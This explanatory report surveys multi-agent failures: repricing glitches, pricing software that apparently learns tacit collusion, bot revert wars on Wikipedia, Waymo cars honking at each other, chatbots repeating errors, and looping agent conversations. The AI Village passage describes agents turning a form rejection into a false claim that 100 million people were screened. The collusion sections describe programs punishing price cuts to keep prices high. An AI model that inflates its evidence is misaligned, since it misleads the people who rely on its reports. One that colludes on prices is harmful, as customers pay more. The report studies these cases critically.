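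The most precise figure comes from the video games retailer Go2Games, whose owner told Channel 4 News that it had shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers had paid £146.59 (*Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch*, 2014). The owner of Kiddymania put its loss at about £20,000 and feared bankruptcy (The Independent, *Amazon 1p glitch*). A third seller told EcommerceBytes that £100,000 worth of stock had sold within two hours.

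These are the sellers' own figures from the first few days, and some may include orders that Amazon later cancelled or goods that customers returned. The largest estimate of the number of items affected, up to 75 million, appears in Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p*, but it came from Feedvisor, a competitor of RepricerExpress. The total loss is uncertain, but several small businesses evidently lost thousands of pounds each. Amazon told them to ask the software company about compensation, and the company's chief executive, Brendan Doherty, would not say whether it would pay.

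### A price war or a software fault?

Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) blames a "self-reinforcing loop" but gives no source. Dana Popescu, who studies pricing at the business school INSEAD, similarly writes in *How Pricing Automation is Impacting E-Commerce* that the software kept pricing goods slightly below the competition until they cost almost nothing. thinkTRIBE suggests the same explanation in *What can be learnt from Amazon’s website price glitch* (2014) but admits that it is a guess.

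RepricerExpress's message to its customers points to a software fault. Channel 4 News reports that the company emailed them that night to say it had asked Amazon to acknowledge "an issue with our software". Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* adds that the software was never supposed to go below the minimum price a seller had set, but it somehow did. Undercutting alone cannot explain this, because a working program would stop at the minimum however strong the competition.

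A price war also doesn't easily explain how fast prices fell. Suppose two sellers of a £20 toy take turns to undercut each other by 1%, or by a penny once 1% is less than that. Each seller would need about 200 cuts to reach 1p, so to get there in an hour, each would have to cut its price every 18 seconds. Rosenman told CNN in 2011 that automated prices changed a few times an hour at most. Software may have become faster by 2014, and larger cuts would mean fewer steps, but a faulty program can set a price of 1p in one step.

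A seller commenting on ChannelX said that only part of its stock had fallen to 1p, mainly on Amazon's German site. A price war could explain this, since it would not lower the prices of products without close competitors, but so could a fault that affected only some of the software's updates.

The most likely explanation is therefore a common-cause failure, in which many businesses lost money at the same time because they used the same faulty service. Each would probably have lost about as much if it had been the only customer. However, the fault may have only removed the minimum prices, after which the programs undercut each other. A record of each product's price during that hour could show which happened, since a fault alone would probably cause a single drop and a price war a series of smaller ones. RepricerExpress said it was investigating but does not seem to have published a cause.

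### Faults at other repricing companies

Even a step-by-step price change can come from one faulty program. In April 2018, customers of another service, Informed Repricer, saw their prices fall in steps to the minimum they had set. The company's incident report, *Pricing errors for listings that have the Buy Box* (2018), explains why. When several businesses offer the same product, Amazon gives one of them the "Buy Box", the main purchase button on the page. Informed's software cut a customer's price until the customer won the Buy Box. A small code change left the customer's identity blank, so the software could not tell when the customer had won and kept cutting. The error affected about 200 customers. From outside it would have looked like a price war, although it required no action from competitors. The minimum prices held, which limited the damage.

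Sellers have also lost money because of faulty data. In *Possible Pricing Error*, a discussion on Amazon's forum for European sellers, one business reports selling £6 items for 67p and losing £2 or £3 on each of more than 300 sales. The seller blames Amazon for sending incorrect shipping charges, which BQool's repricing program then subtracted from the price. If that is right, the program worked as designed but received false data, like the heaters that responded to a false weather reading.

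Price limits can contain both feedback loops and software faults, as long as something besides the faulty program also enforces them. Amazon UK had announced such a rule the week before the penny sale. EcommerceBytes reports that from 14 January 2015, sellers could no longer opt out of all of Amazon's checks for pricing errors. They had to set a minimum and maximum price for each product, or Amazon would deactivate the listing when its own checks detected a likely error. Such limits can prevent a $23 million textbook or a one-penny games console, but they can't stop software from steadily raising prices within the range a seller has approved.

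## Pricing software and higher prices for petrol, online goods and rent

Pricing programs can also hurt customers without setting prices that look absurd. If competing sellers' programs stop undercutting each other, customers pay a little more than they would in a competitive market. Economists have found signs of this at German petrol stations and in some online markets. A US dispute about rents involves much larger sums, but the landlords used one company's software and gave it private data, so it is less clear that separate agents were responding to each other.

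### How programs can keep prices high without communicating

Suppose two petrol stations stand on opposite sides of a road and sell 10,000 litres a day between them. At equal prices they sell 5,000 litres each. If one charges a cent less per litre, it sells 8,000 and the other sells 2,000. Both charge 10 cents a litre more than the petrol costs them, so each earns €500 a day.

If the owners check each other's prices once a day, undercutting is profitable. The first station cuts its margin to 9 cents and earns €720 that day, while the other earns €200. The next day the second station cuts its margin to 8 cents. Owners who think only a day ahead and change prices a cent at a time keep cutting until both margins are 2 cents and each station earns €100 a day. They stop there because the extra sales from another cut wouldn't make up for the lower margin.

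Now suppose each station has a program that checks the other's price every five minutes and matches any cut. The first station again cuts its margin to 9 cents, but it keeps the extra customers for only five minutes and earns about 76 cents from them. After that, both stations sell 5,000 litres a day at the lower margin, and each earns €50 a day less than before. Cutting no longer pays, so margins stay at 10 cents. Drivers pay 8 cents a litre more than they would if the owners checked once a day.

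The programs only need to see each other's prices, not exchange messages. If they couldn't see them, price cuts would be profitable again, so this harm passes the interaction test. A programmer can write the matching rule, or a program can learn from its own sales that price cuts are unprofitable.

Matching explains how a high price lasts but not how it comes about, since one program has to raise its price first and lose customers until the other follows. The idea that programs might learn to do this dates from around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), but it became a major topic only after Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published simulations in 2020. Their programs learned by trying out prices in a simulated market and eventually settled on prices above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices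 for a while before both raised their prices again.

Language models have since kept prices high in pricing games too. Most simulations with learning programs involve two sellers running the same program, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), but theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion is harder with more sellers.

Pricing software can raise prices without collusion. Brown and MacKay, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, describe how this can happen when one seller updates its prices much faster than another. The slower seller knows that the faster one will quickly undercut any price it chooses, so it has little to gain from a low price and charges more. Both sellers end up with higher prices, and neither has to punish the other for cutting prices.

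### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest field evidence of tacit collusion by separate programs. It examines petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, stations there have had to report every price change immediately to a government database. The authorities wanted to help drivers find cheap petrol, partly because they suspected tacit collusion, but pricing programs can use the same data to watch competitors.

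Stations did not announce that they were using the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from their prices. Two of them explain the method in a separate article (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They tracked how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to changes in the oil price and in the local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

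Adopters might have differed from other stations in ways that also affected their profits, such as having better managers. To get around this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A decision at Shell's headquarters affects whether a station gets the software, but it should have little to do with that station's manager. On this basis, adoption raised a station's margin by roughly 15%. (The margin here is the gap between the retail and wholesale prices.)

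Pricing software could raise margins without collusion by predicting demand better, but it should then also raise them at stations with no competitors nearby. Assad and colleagues found an increase only at stations that had competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in areas where none had. This is the closest that field evidence on pricing comes to the interaction test, because a program competing with people had no measurable effect on margins.

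An earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), gives more detail about areas with two stations. Where both adopted pricing software, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre and pump prices by 4 cents, or about 3%. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it. If better forecasts had caused the increase, it should have come sooner, so the delay suggests that the programs took time to learn that undercutting was unprofitable. After adoption, a station also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

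The inferred adoption dates are the weakest part of the study. A station might start changing its prices more often because of a new manager or company policy, and be mistaken for an adopter. Random mistakes of this kind would probably make differences between areas harder to detect rather than create them. A more serious problem is that the researchers identified adopters partly by how fast they responded to competitors, so it is unsurprising that adopters matched price cuts quickly. That objection does not apply to margins, which were not used to identify adopters, and it does not explain why the stations became quicker to match cuts but not rises.

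The estimated effect has changed between versions of the study. A 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues put the average increase in margins at 9%, and at 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing software. People still quote these figures, although the published ones are 15% and almost 40%. The 2021 version used three signs of adoption instead of four and classified about 30% of stations as adopters. In each version, margins rose when competing stations all adopted the software, but not when only one did.

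They also could not see which program each station used. Harrington (2024), an economist who studies collusion, writes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations bought the same program, the higher margins might come partly from one supplier setting prices for both. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software companies or petrol brands.

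In Sweden, by contrast, Friberg (2025) found in *Pricing Algorithms* that margins were on average somewhat lower at petrol stations using AI pricing, although these stations charged relatively more during the afternoon rush. Three of Sweden's four major chains used programs with fixed rules, so a station with AI pricing may rarely have competed with another. But Friberg also found that programs responded to price cuts faster than people did, which can make cutting prices unprofitable.

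Petrol companies can also coordinate prices without software that learns. In Australia, four large retailers raised their margins by roughly 30% by coordinating when they raised prices, according to the economist David Byrne in UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*. Two raised prices first, and the others could win some extra customers by waiting a few hours before following.

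### Amazon and Bol.com

On Amazon, repricing software seems to make goods cheaper at first. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* compared prices before and after sellers started using it. The sellers cut their own prices by about 17% on average, and market prices fell by nearly 10%.

Companies that make repricing software then found a way to limit the undercutting. Suppose two programs have pushed the price of a toy from $20 down to $15. One of them jumps back to $20. If the other's rule is to stay a cent below its competitor, it moves to $19.99, and the undercutting starts again. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted this strategy, which Musolff calls "resetting". If this followed a fall of nearly 10%, the price would end up about where it was before anyone used the software.

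Musolff's model suggests that the average price over one of these cycles is as high as a monopolist would charge. But the cycles were rare, even among products with at least one seller using repricing software, so shoppers may well have gained overall during the period Musolff studied.

The strategy also came from people. The Sling, a competition policy site, points out that some repricing companies advertise that their products "avoid price wars" and try to raise prices once the seller using them has won the Buy Box. The programs respond to each other, but the designers of at least one chose its responses in order to raise prices.

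In *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, Wieting and Sapi studied about 2,800 popular products for more than two months on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. Sellers using pricing programs sometimes raised the price of the most prominent offer and sometimes lowered it. Prices were particularly high when two programs competed, which resembles the German result. This pattern is consistent with collusion, but two months is a short time to rule out other differences between the products.

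Coordination between programs might even help shoppers in some markets. Sellers on Amazon also bid against each other for advertising space. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), learning programs in a simulated market held down their advertising bids, which reduced sellers' costs and led to lower prices when shoppers found it hard to compare products. In real Amazon data, heavier use of algorithms was also associated with lower prices where products were harder to compare.

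### RealPage and US rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and several states sued it, and in January 2025 they added six property management companies to the case. The department summarises its allegations in the *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) that accompanied its settlement with RealPage.

The main allegation was that competing landlords had agreed to share private information through RealPage. Two of its products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, collected data on rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy. RealPage used the data to train its models and to recommend rents to other landlords in the same area. These recommendations therefore drew on what nearby tenants had agreed to pay, not just on advertised rents.

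The department also alleged that RealPage had designed the software to align competitors' prices. Rules that the company called "guardrails" overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up. Landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings that RealPage organised. The department further accused the company of monopolising the market for this kind of software.

In November 2025, RealPage agreed to a settlement that bars its software from using competing landlords' private data to recommend rents, with a few narrow exceptions. RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old and do not come from current leases. Any limit on how far a recommended rent can move must apply equally to increases and decreases, and landlords must be free to reject recommendations. An outside monitor will check compliance for three years. RealPage pays no damages and admits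 no wrongdoing, Fortune (2025) reports.

A group that favours tougher competition enforcement objected to the settlement, but on 1 May 2026 the government told the court that the settlement resolved the problem (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). The judge approved it that month (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). North Carolina was still pursuing its own case at the time, WSOC-TV reported.

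Renters sued separately, naming RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, run by Angeion Group. The settlements are therefore not evidence that the software raised rents, and the amount does not measure what tenants lost.

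### What the software may have cost tenants

The most detailed estimate comes from Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. They used old industry surveys, press releases and managers' social media profiles to work out which US apartment buildings had pricing software between 2005 and 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data had it.

Some of the findings support RealPage's view of its product. During the 2008–2010 recession, buildings with the software charged lower rents and had fewer empty flats than similar buildings without it. In the recovery, they charged higher rents and had more empty flats. Software that only responded faster to the market would produce both patterns.

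Other results suggest coordination. Buildings with the software charged higher rents and had more empty flats in neighbourhoods where many others used the same program. If the software only helped landlords respond faster, rents and occupancy should move in the same direction. Higher costs in those neighbourhoods could still explain the difference, so Calder-Wang and Kim modelled how renters choose between flats and tested which pricing behaviour fitted best. A model in which users of the same program maximised their combined profits fitted the data better than one in which each landlord maximised its own. They found no significant sign of coordination between users of different programs.

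On this model, coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each affected flat in 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for the 4.2 million flats they count is closer to $1.3 billion. Slides they presented six days after the paper's date give $53 a month, or about $2.7 billion a year. The average rent in their ten-city sample was $1,431 a month, so the two estimates are about 2% and 4% of the rent.

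White House economists had estimated a higher figure, $70 a month or $3.8 billion in 2023, in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). This figure also came from a model, which used an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates of how renters respond to prices, as the economists explain in an appendix, *The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing in Rental Housing* (2024). In those estimates, demand for a building's flats falls by about 4.8% if it alone raises its rent by 1%, but by only about 1.9% if all buildings do so, because renters have fewer cheaper places to go. Landlords who set rents together can therefore charge more. The economists used the model to calculate how much more, and did not compare actual rents with and without coordination.

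RealPage denies wrongdoing and defends its use of combined, anonymous data. According to The Real Deal (2025), its lawyers say that the data historically pushed rents down and that landlords do not have to follow the recommendations. The company complained that the White House economists had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024). Calder-Wang and Kim's results support the claim about lower rents during the recession, but not in the years that followed.

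Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue that coordination might not raise rents by much when most buildings are nearly full. Landlords with few empty flats can take few tenants from more expensive competitors, so they gain less by agreeing not to compete. The three researchers summarise the argument in PYMNTS and use it to explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is so small.

### Separate agents or one supplier?

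The RealPage case does not fit the definition of multi-agent harm well. Landlords could accept or reject the software's recommendations, although some used a feature that accepted them automatically. The more basic problem is that competing landlords used the same company's program. If it had private data from competitors and recommended higher rents to them, the coordination could have happened inside one system.

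The results meet half of the interaction test, since the effect appears when many landlords in one area use the same program. It is harder to say what would have happened if the program had kept each landlord's data separate. Shared information can change prices without collusion. A landlord who learns that every building nearby is full may raise the rent, whether the information comes from the program or a newspaper. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a method to separate this effect from collusion, but their work is still preliminary.

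The settlement may provide a partial answer. It removes most private data about competitors from the calculation of each rent, which comes close to the second half of the test. If rents in buildings that use RealPage's software fall relative to rents in similar buildings nearby, that would suggest the shared data had been raising them. But the settlement also changed several other features, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of the data.

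A study of the Australian electricity market shows that a shared supplier can also matter when programs act on their own. Owners of large batteries there use software that decides when to sell stored electricity and at what price. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) recalculated what the market price would have been if a battery had offered more electricity during the evening peak. Batteries often passed up profitable sales when those sales would have lowered the price earned by competitors' batteries running the same software. The effect appeared only when one supplier's software controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity close to setting the price.

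Similar programs might act alike because they receive the same information, so Eschenbaum also tested 500 comparison groups of batteries that used other suppliers' software. None fitted the pattern as well as the batteries that shared a supplier. Eschenbaum estimates the cost to consumers at $5.5 million a year. But no one can tell without seeing the code whether the batteries' programs respond to one another or a single system manages all the batteries.

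The RealPage case is best described as competitors sharing data through one supplier, and the German case as probable interaction between agents. They also differ legally. Clark and Ershov explain that in most countries, competing firms can each decide to use pricing software without breaking competition law, even if the programs end up setting high prices, because the firms have not communicated. In the RealPage case, the Justice Department could cite agreements to share data.

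### Large losses in small amounts

Pricing software may have caused more financial harm than anything else people cite as multi-agent risk. Estimates for US rents range from about $1.3 billion to $3.8 billion a year, while the lasting losses from the 2010 flash crash were probably a few hundred million dollars in total. But the rent case, which has the largest figures, fits the definition least well. Nobody seems to have worked out a total for German petrol. A station that sells 3 million litres a year at an extra 3.2 cents per litre would earn €96,000 more, and the total would depend on how many stations are in areas where every competitor has adopted the software.

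Each customer loses a small amount. A driver filling a 50-litre tank would pay about €2 more. A tenant paying an extra $25 a month loses $300 a year, which matters to someone on a low income. But the tenant never sees the rent that landlords would have charged if they had competed.

Economists therefore have to compare actual prices with an estimate of what prices would otherwise have been. That estimate depends on their assumptions, which is why the figure for rents could range from $25 to $70 a month. They also need complete price records. Assad and colleagues could carry out their study because German law requires every petrol station to report its prices, and few other markets have such complete records.

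## Loops between bots, from Wikipedia edits to language-model agents

Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, with the time of each edit and the account that made it, so anyone can check how its bots have interacted. Two teams of researchers used these records to study whether the bots had been fighting, and reached opposite conclusions.

Interactions between other bots are less well documented. In San Francisco, self-driving taxis honked at each other at night. Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated a mistake made by Google's chatbot, Bard. Language-model agents have kept conversations going long after they stopped producing anything useful. Two of them supposedly ran up a $47,000 bill that way, but the story comes from a company that was selling a remedy, and the figures in it are inconsistent.

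### Counting reverts on Wikipedia

A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits pages from its own account, following rules its owner wrote. Bots fix spelling, remove vandalism and maintain links, and in 2014 they made about 15% of all edits. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) looked for conflict between bots by counting reverts, which are edits that undo someone else's edit by restoring an earlier version of the page.

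"Even Good Bots Fight" covers 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010 and identifies 1,549 bots. To find reverts, the researchers computed a hash for each version of an article, a short code that changes whenever the text changes. If the seventh version of a page had the same hash as the fifth, the editor who made the seventh had reverted the editor who made the sixth. A computer can apply this rule to millions of edits in any language without anyone reading them.

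On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the period, while the average human editor reverted other people 3 times. The figure for bots was 185 on the Portuguese edition and 24 on the German one. Among pairs of English bots with any reverts between them, 46% had reverts both ways, compared with 9% of human pairs. The typical gap between bot reverts was about a month, and some exchanges went on for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement", and the press wrote about bot wars.

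The figure of 105 is less striking given that bots make far more edits than people, as the researchers pointed out. About 0.2% of bots' edits on English Wikipedia were reverts of other bots, while about 8% of human edits were reverts of other people, so people reverted each other about 40 times as often per edit.

Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between the language editions. The same few bots and the same articles, such as those on Estonia, Niels Bohr and Arnold Schwarzenegger, recurred across languages. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested that the editions had slightly different naming rules and that bot owners had no formal way to coordinate.

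### An edit that looks like a fight

Geiger and Halfaker disputed this in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017). Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, and both had studied its bots for years. They pointed out that the English edition has had a Bot Approvals Group since 2004, which must approve each task before a bot starts it. Any administrator can block a malfunctioning bot.

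Their main example is Addbot, which undid 146,614 edits by other bots on the English Wikipedia between 5 and 25 March 2013. Until then, each article had contained its own list of links to the same article in other languages. Each link was a hidden line of text, such as the one on the English page on Japan that pointed to the French page "Japon". Dozens of bots kept these lists up to date. The lists became redundant when a shared database called Wikidata began to store the links for all languages in one place.

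Suppose a bot added the French link to the Japan page in 2009, and in 2013 Addbot checked that Wikidata had the link and deleted it from the page. If nothing else on the page had changed, the text would be identical to the version before the 2009 edit. A program that looks for reverts by comparing hashes would then count Addbot's edit as undoing the first bot's work. But the first bot's link had been useful for four years, and readers could still click on it in the sidebar because it now came from Wikidata. Addbot's owner, Adam Shoreland, had asked for permission, and volunteers had discussed and approved the task within two days.

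Addbot did this work after the period Tsvetkova and colleagues studied, so its edits explain none of the reverts they counted. The edits show only that their method can count a clean-up as a conflict. To find out how often that happens, Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language editions up to the end of 2016.

They first looked at how long each edit had lasted before another bot undid it. The median was 62 days in articles and 138 days in English articles. These long gaps are fairly weak evidence against conflict, because bots work through articles in turn and two bots with contradictory instructions might take weeks to get back to the same page.

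Geiger and Halfaker's second measure is more convincing. Of 244,793 reverts between bots in English articles, 93.2% were the only revert between those two bots on that page, meaning the bot whose edit was undone did not restore it. Only a handful of cases involved two bots reverting each other more than twice in the same article.

This can be consistent with the finding that 46% of English bot pairs had reverted each other in both directions, because the two studies covered different periods and counted reverts differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across the whole site. If one bot removes another's outdated link from the page on Estonia in March, and the second removes one of the first bot's links from the page on Uzbekistan in July, they count as having reverted each other. Geiger and Halfaker looked at each page separately and would count these as two unrelated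 reverts.

They then examined samples of the reverts, including the bots' edit summaries and related discussions. When they identified a type of edit, they searched the summaries for similar ones and checked a random sample by hand. They found some real conflicts, but the overwhelming majority of the reverts were routine work. Many involved redirects, pages that send a reader from one title to another. Suppose editors rename an article and later change the name back. One bot updates the redirect after the first change, and another does so after the second. This restores the redirect's original text, so the second bot appears to have reverted the first, although both were following editors' decisions.

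Later researchers seem to have accepted this reading. A research review reposted on HackerNoon describes back-and-forth reverts between bots as mostly productive maintenance, or as a sign of disagreement between the bots' owners. The two teams partly agree about what happened next. Tsvetkova and colleagues believed the conflict they had observed ended when Wikidata took over the links. Geiger and Halfaker found that reverts between bots in English articles rose about sevenfold from 2010 to 2013, during the clean-up, and had returned to the 2010 level by 2016.

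The few real fights pass the interaction test, because a bot can keep undoing another bot's edits only if the other keeps making them. The fights wasted some computing power and may have left a few pages without a correct link for a while. Neither team identified anyone who suffered greater harm, and an interviewer for the Oxford Internet Institute, where Tsvetkova and colleagues worked, noted that Wikipedia considered the problem minor.

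### Waymo's honking taxis

In July 2024 Waymo, a self-driving taxi company, began using a car park in San Francisco where its cars could wait between rides. The cars honk when another car or an object gets too close, according to *Self-Driving Waymos Keep Honking At Each Other* (Kothari, 2024). The feature is meant to prevent collisions, but with many taxis pulling in and out of spaces, they honked at each other, sometimes at four in the morning.

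People in the flats next door complained. One of them, Russell Pofsky, said he had woken up more often in two weeks than in the previous 20 years combined, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Cars Honk at Each Other Throughout the Night, Disturbing SF Neighbors*. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that its cars "may briefly honk while navigating our parking lots". Another resident, Randol White, disputed that description in Futurism's coverage.

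The honking by Waymo's cars began on 28 July, and at least two software updates failed to stop it, as NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reports. The company was still promising a solution in mid-August, according to the OECD's AI incident entry *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Noise Disturbance in San Francisco* (2024).

A taxi alone in the car park would have had nothing to honk at, so the case passes the interaction test. The cars honked at whatever came close, not in reply to other horns, so it probably wasn't a feedback loop. The residents, who had nothing to do with the taxis, lost sleep, which is a mild but realised harm. One company wrote the software for every car, so it could change how all of them behaved. Nobody had that control over both of the booksellers' programs that drove up the price of a textbook on Amazon.

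Later, three Waymo cars also blocked a San Francisco street because none could get past the others. InsideEVs reports that someone who appeared to be a Waymo technician got into one and moved it. In California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, an engineering expert named Banafa explained that human drivers settle such situations with eye contact and gestures. When each car follows its own cautious rules, all of them may wait, which is miscoordination in Hammond and colleagues' sense.

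### How Bing came to repeat Bard's mistake

In March 2023 Bing's chatbot told users that Google had shut down Bard, which was in fact a new product that Google had just made available. The false claim reached Bing in four steps:

1. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, someone joked that Google would shut Bard down within a year. Google has a reputation for closing its own services.
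2. Juan Buis, a writer who works on app design, asked Bard how long it would be before Google shut it down. Bard took the joke as fact and replied that this had already happened, on 21 March, because too few people were using it. Buis posted the answer on Twitter.
3. Journalists reported Bard's answer as a blunder, including in Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* (2023).
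4. Bing's chatbot found these articles, misread them, and gave the shutdown as fact.

James Vincent traced the chain in The Verge's *Google and Microsoft's chatbots are already citing one another* (2023). A third chatbot also had a small part in it, because someone on Hacker News had used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the shutdown, according to the passage quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2023).

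The Verge's headline overstates the evidence. Bing cited an article about Bard, but nothing in the chain shows Bard citing Bing, so there was no loop. The article Bing cited was also correct. Bing's mistake depended on Bard's, but both chatbots erred by misreading something a person had written, and Bard did so independently of Bing. The case therefore meets only part of the interaction test. Both systems were also answering questions rather than acting on their own, so they barely count as agents.

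The harm was a false statement about a company. Anyone could disprove it by opening Bard, and nobody seems to have lost money. The Windows Central journalist who had reported the mistake complained in *Google Bard and Bing Chat made it look like I shared fake news* about appearing to be the source of the claim.

### From a rejection to 100 million beneficiaries

A false claim spread among language-model agents in AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do. The project gives agents built on different companies' models a shared goal, a group chat, email accounts and a computer each. It began with four agents running for two hours a day and has grown to 27 running for eight. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, is an outside observer's account of the project.

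When the goal was to reduce global poverty, the agents built a website that checks which benefits a person can claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International, which works on hunger and poverty, sent a polite rejection that was probably automatic. The agents treated the reply as evidence that their tool was useful and made a note to mention it in future emails. They inflated the claim as they reused it, and by the end were telling people outside the project that Heifer's teams had used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut screening time by 90%.

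These agents keep notes because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. An agent adds to its notes after every 40 actions and shortens them when they get too long. The notes tend to lose doubts and keep conclusions, so an agent working alone could exaggerate a claim. In a group, other agents also read the claim, repeat it and treat their agreement as confirmation. Kozobarich's account does not separate the two effects, so it is unclear how much the interaction added.

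The false statements reached real people, so this is more than a laboratory result. But there is no report that anyone relied on them, and researchers had given the agents their goal to see what the agents would do.

### Conversations that do not end

Since 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let a Claude agent called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office as an experiment called Project Vend. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, and staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value. For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius better tools and two other agents to work with: Clothius, which handled merchandise, and a chief executive called Seymour Cash, which was supposed to control Claudius's spending.

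The shop became profitable, but the chief executive agent may not have been the reason. The agent cut discounts by about 80%, but tripled refunds and doubled store credit. At night, when there were no customers, the two agents sometimes stopped discussing business and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence", according to The Decoder article *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

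Claude models often end up exchanging mantras and spiral emojis when they talk to each other without a task. In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, two Anthropic researchers explain how this probably happens. The models finish their original topic and begin to thank each other. Training has made each model slightly inclined to take a conversation in a warm, open-hearted direction, and because each reply builds on the last, the small steps add up over 50 replies. This feedback loop needs two models, because a person would normally change the subject or leave. The conversations used some of Anthropic's computing time.

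*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a series of staged tests, shows how little such a conversation can cost. Researchers deliberately started two agents talking by asking a question about how agents should coordinate. The agents were still replying to each other at least nine days later and had used about 60,000 tokens, the pieces of words by which companies charge for the text a model reads and writes. At late-2025 prices for a mid-range model, say $15 per million tokens written and less for tokens read, the whole exchange would have cost under a dollar.

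The researchers got the idea from an incident in which two of their agents seemed unable to stop writing. The agents' owner panicked and shut one down. The message history later showed that a user had been stepping in every few messages to make them write more. Without that history, the incident would have been recorded as a loop between agents.

### The $47,000 conversation

In the best-known story of this kind, a company links four language-model agents so they can research market data. One agent asks another for help, the second asks the first to clarify, and the two go back and forth for 11 days before anyone notices, by which time the bill is $47,000.

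According to Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, the story began as an article on the blogging site Medium, and the website Tech Startups picked it up in November 2025. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names the writer as Teja Kusireddy, an engineer. The fullest summary, ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), identifies the company as GetOnStack. The Medium article then promotes a GetOnStack product as a way to prevent such losses and offers early customers a special price. ZenML warns that the account is promotional and that nobody has independently checked its claims about the product.

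The article lists the agents' weekly costs over four weeks as $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400. These total $25,658, a little over half of $47,000. If the loop ran for the last 11 days of that period, it could account for at most $24,640, the combined cost of the third and fourth weeks, and could not explain the sevenfold rise between the first week and the second. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a shortened version of the article republished by Data Party THU, has the same first and last weekly figures and the same total, so ZenML probably did not introduce the discrepancy.

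A bill of $47,000 over 11 days, or about $3 a minute, is possible. A model reads the conversation so far before each reply, and the provider charges for that reading as well as for the reply. Anhaia gives a price of $3 per million tokens read for one Anthropic model. At that price, the agents would have had to read about a million tokens a minute. They could have done so by sending five replies a minute and rereading 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 words, before each one. A badly designed system might do that, but none of these accounts mentions which model the agents used, how long their messages were, or an invoice or log that would show whether the bill was real.

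The story has become more definite as people have repeated it. Anhaia writes "That number is real" without giving evidence, and adds that one agent kept asking the other to clarify "section 3.2". Carpenter (2026) writes in *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days* that all four agents were caught in a "retry loop", and dates the incident to November 2025, the month Tech Startups retold the story. Goryachev (2026) calls it "a real documented incident" in *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days*.

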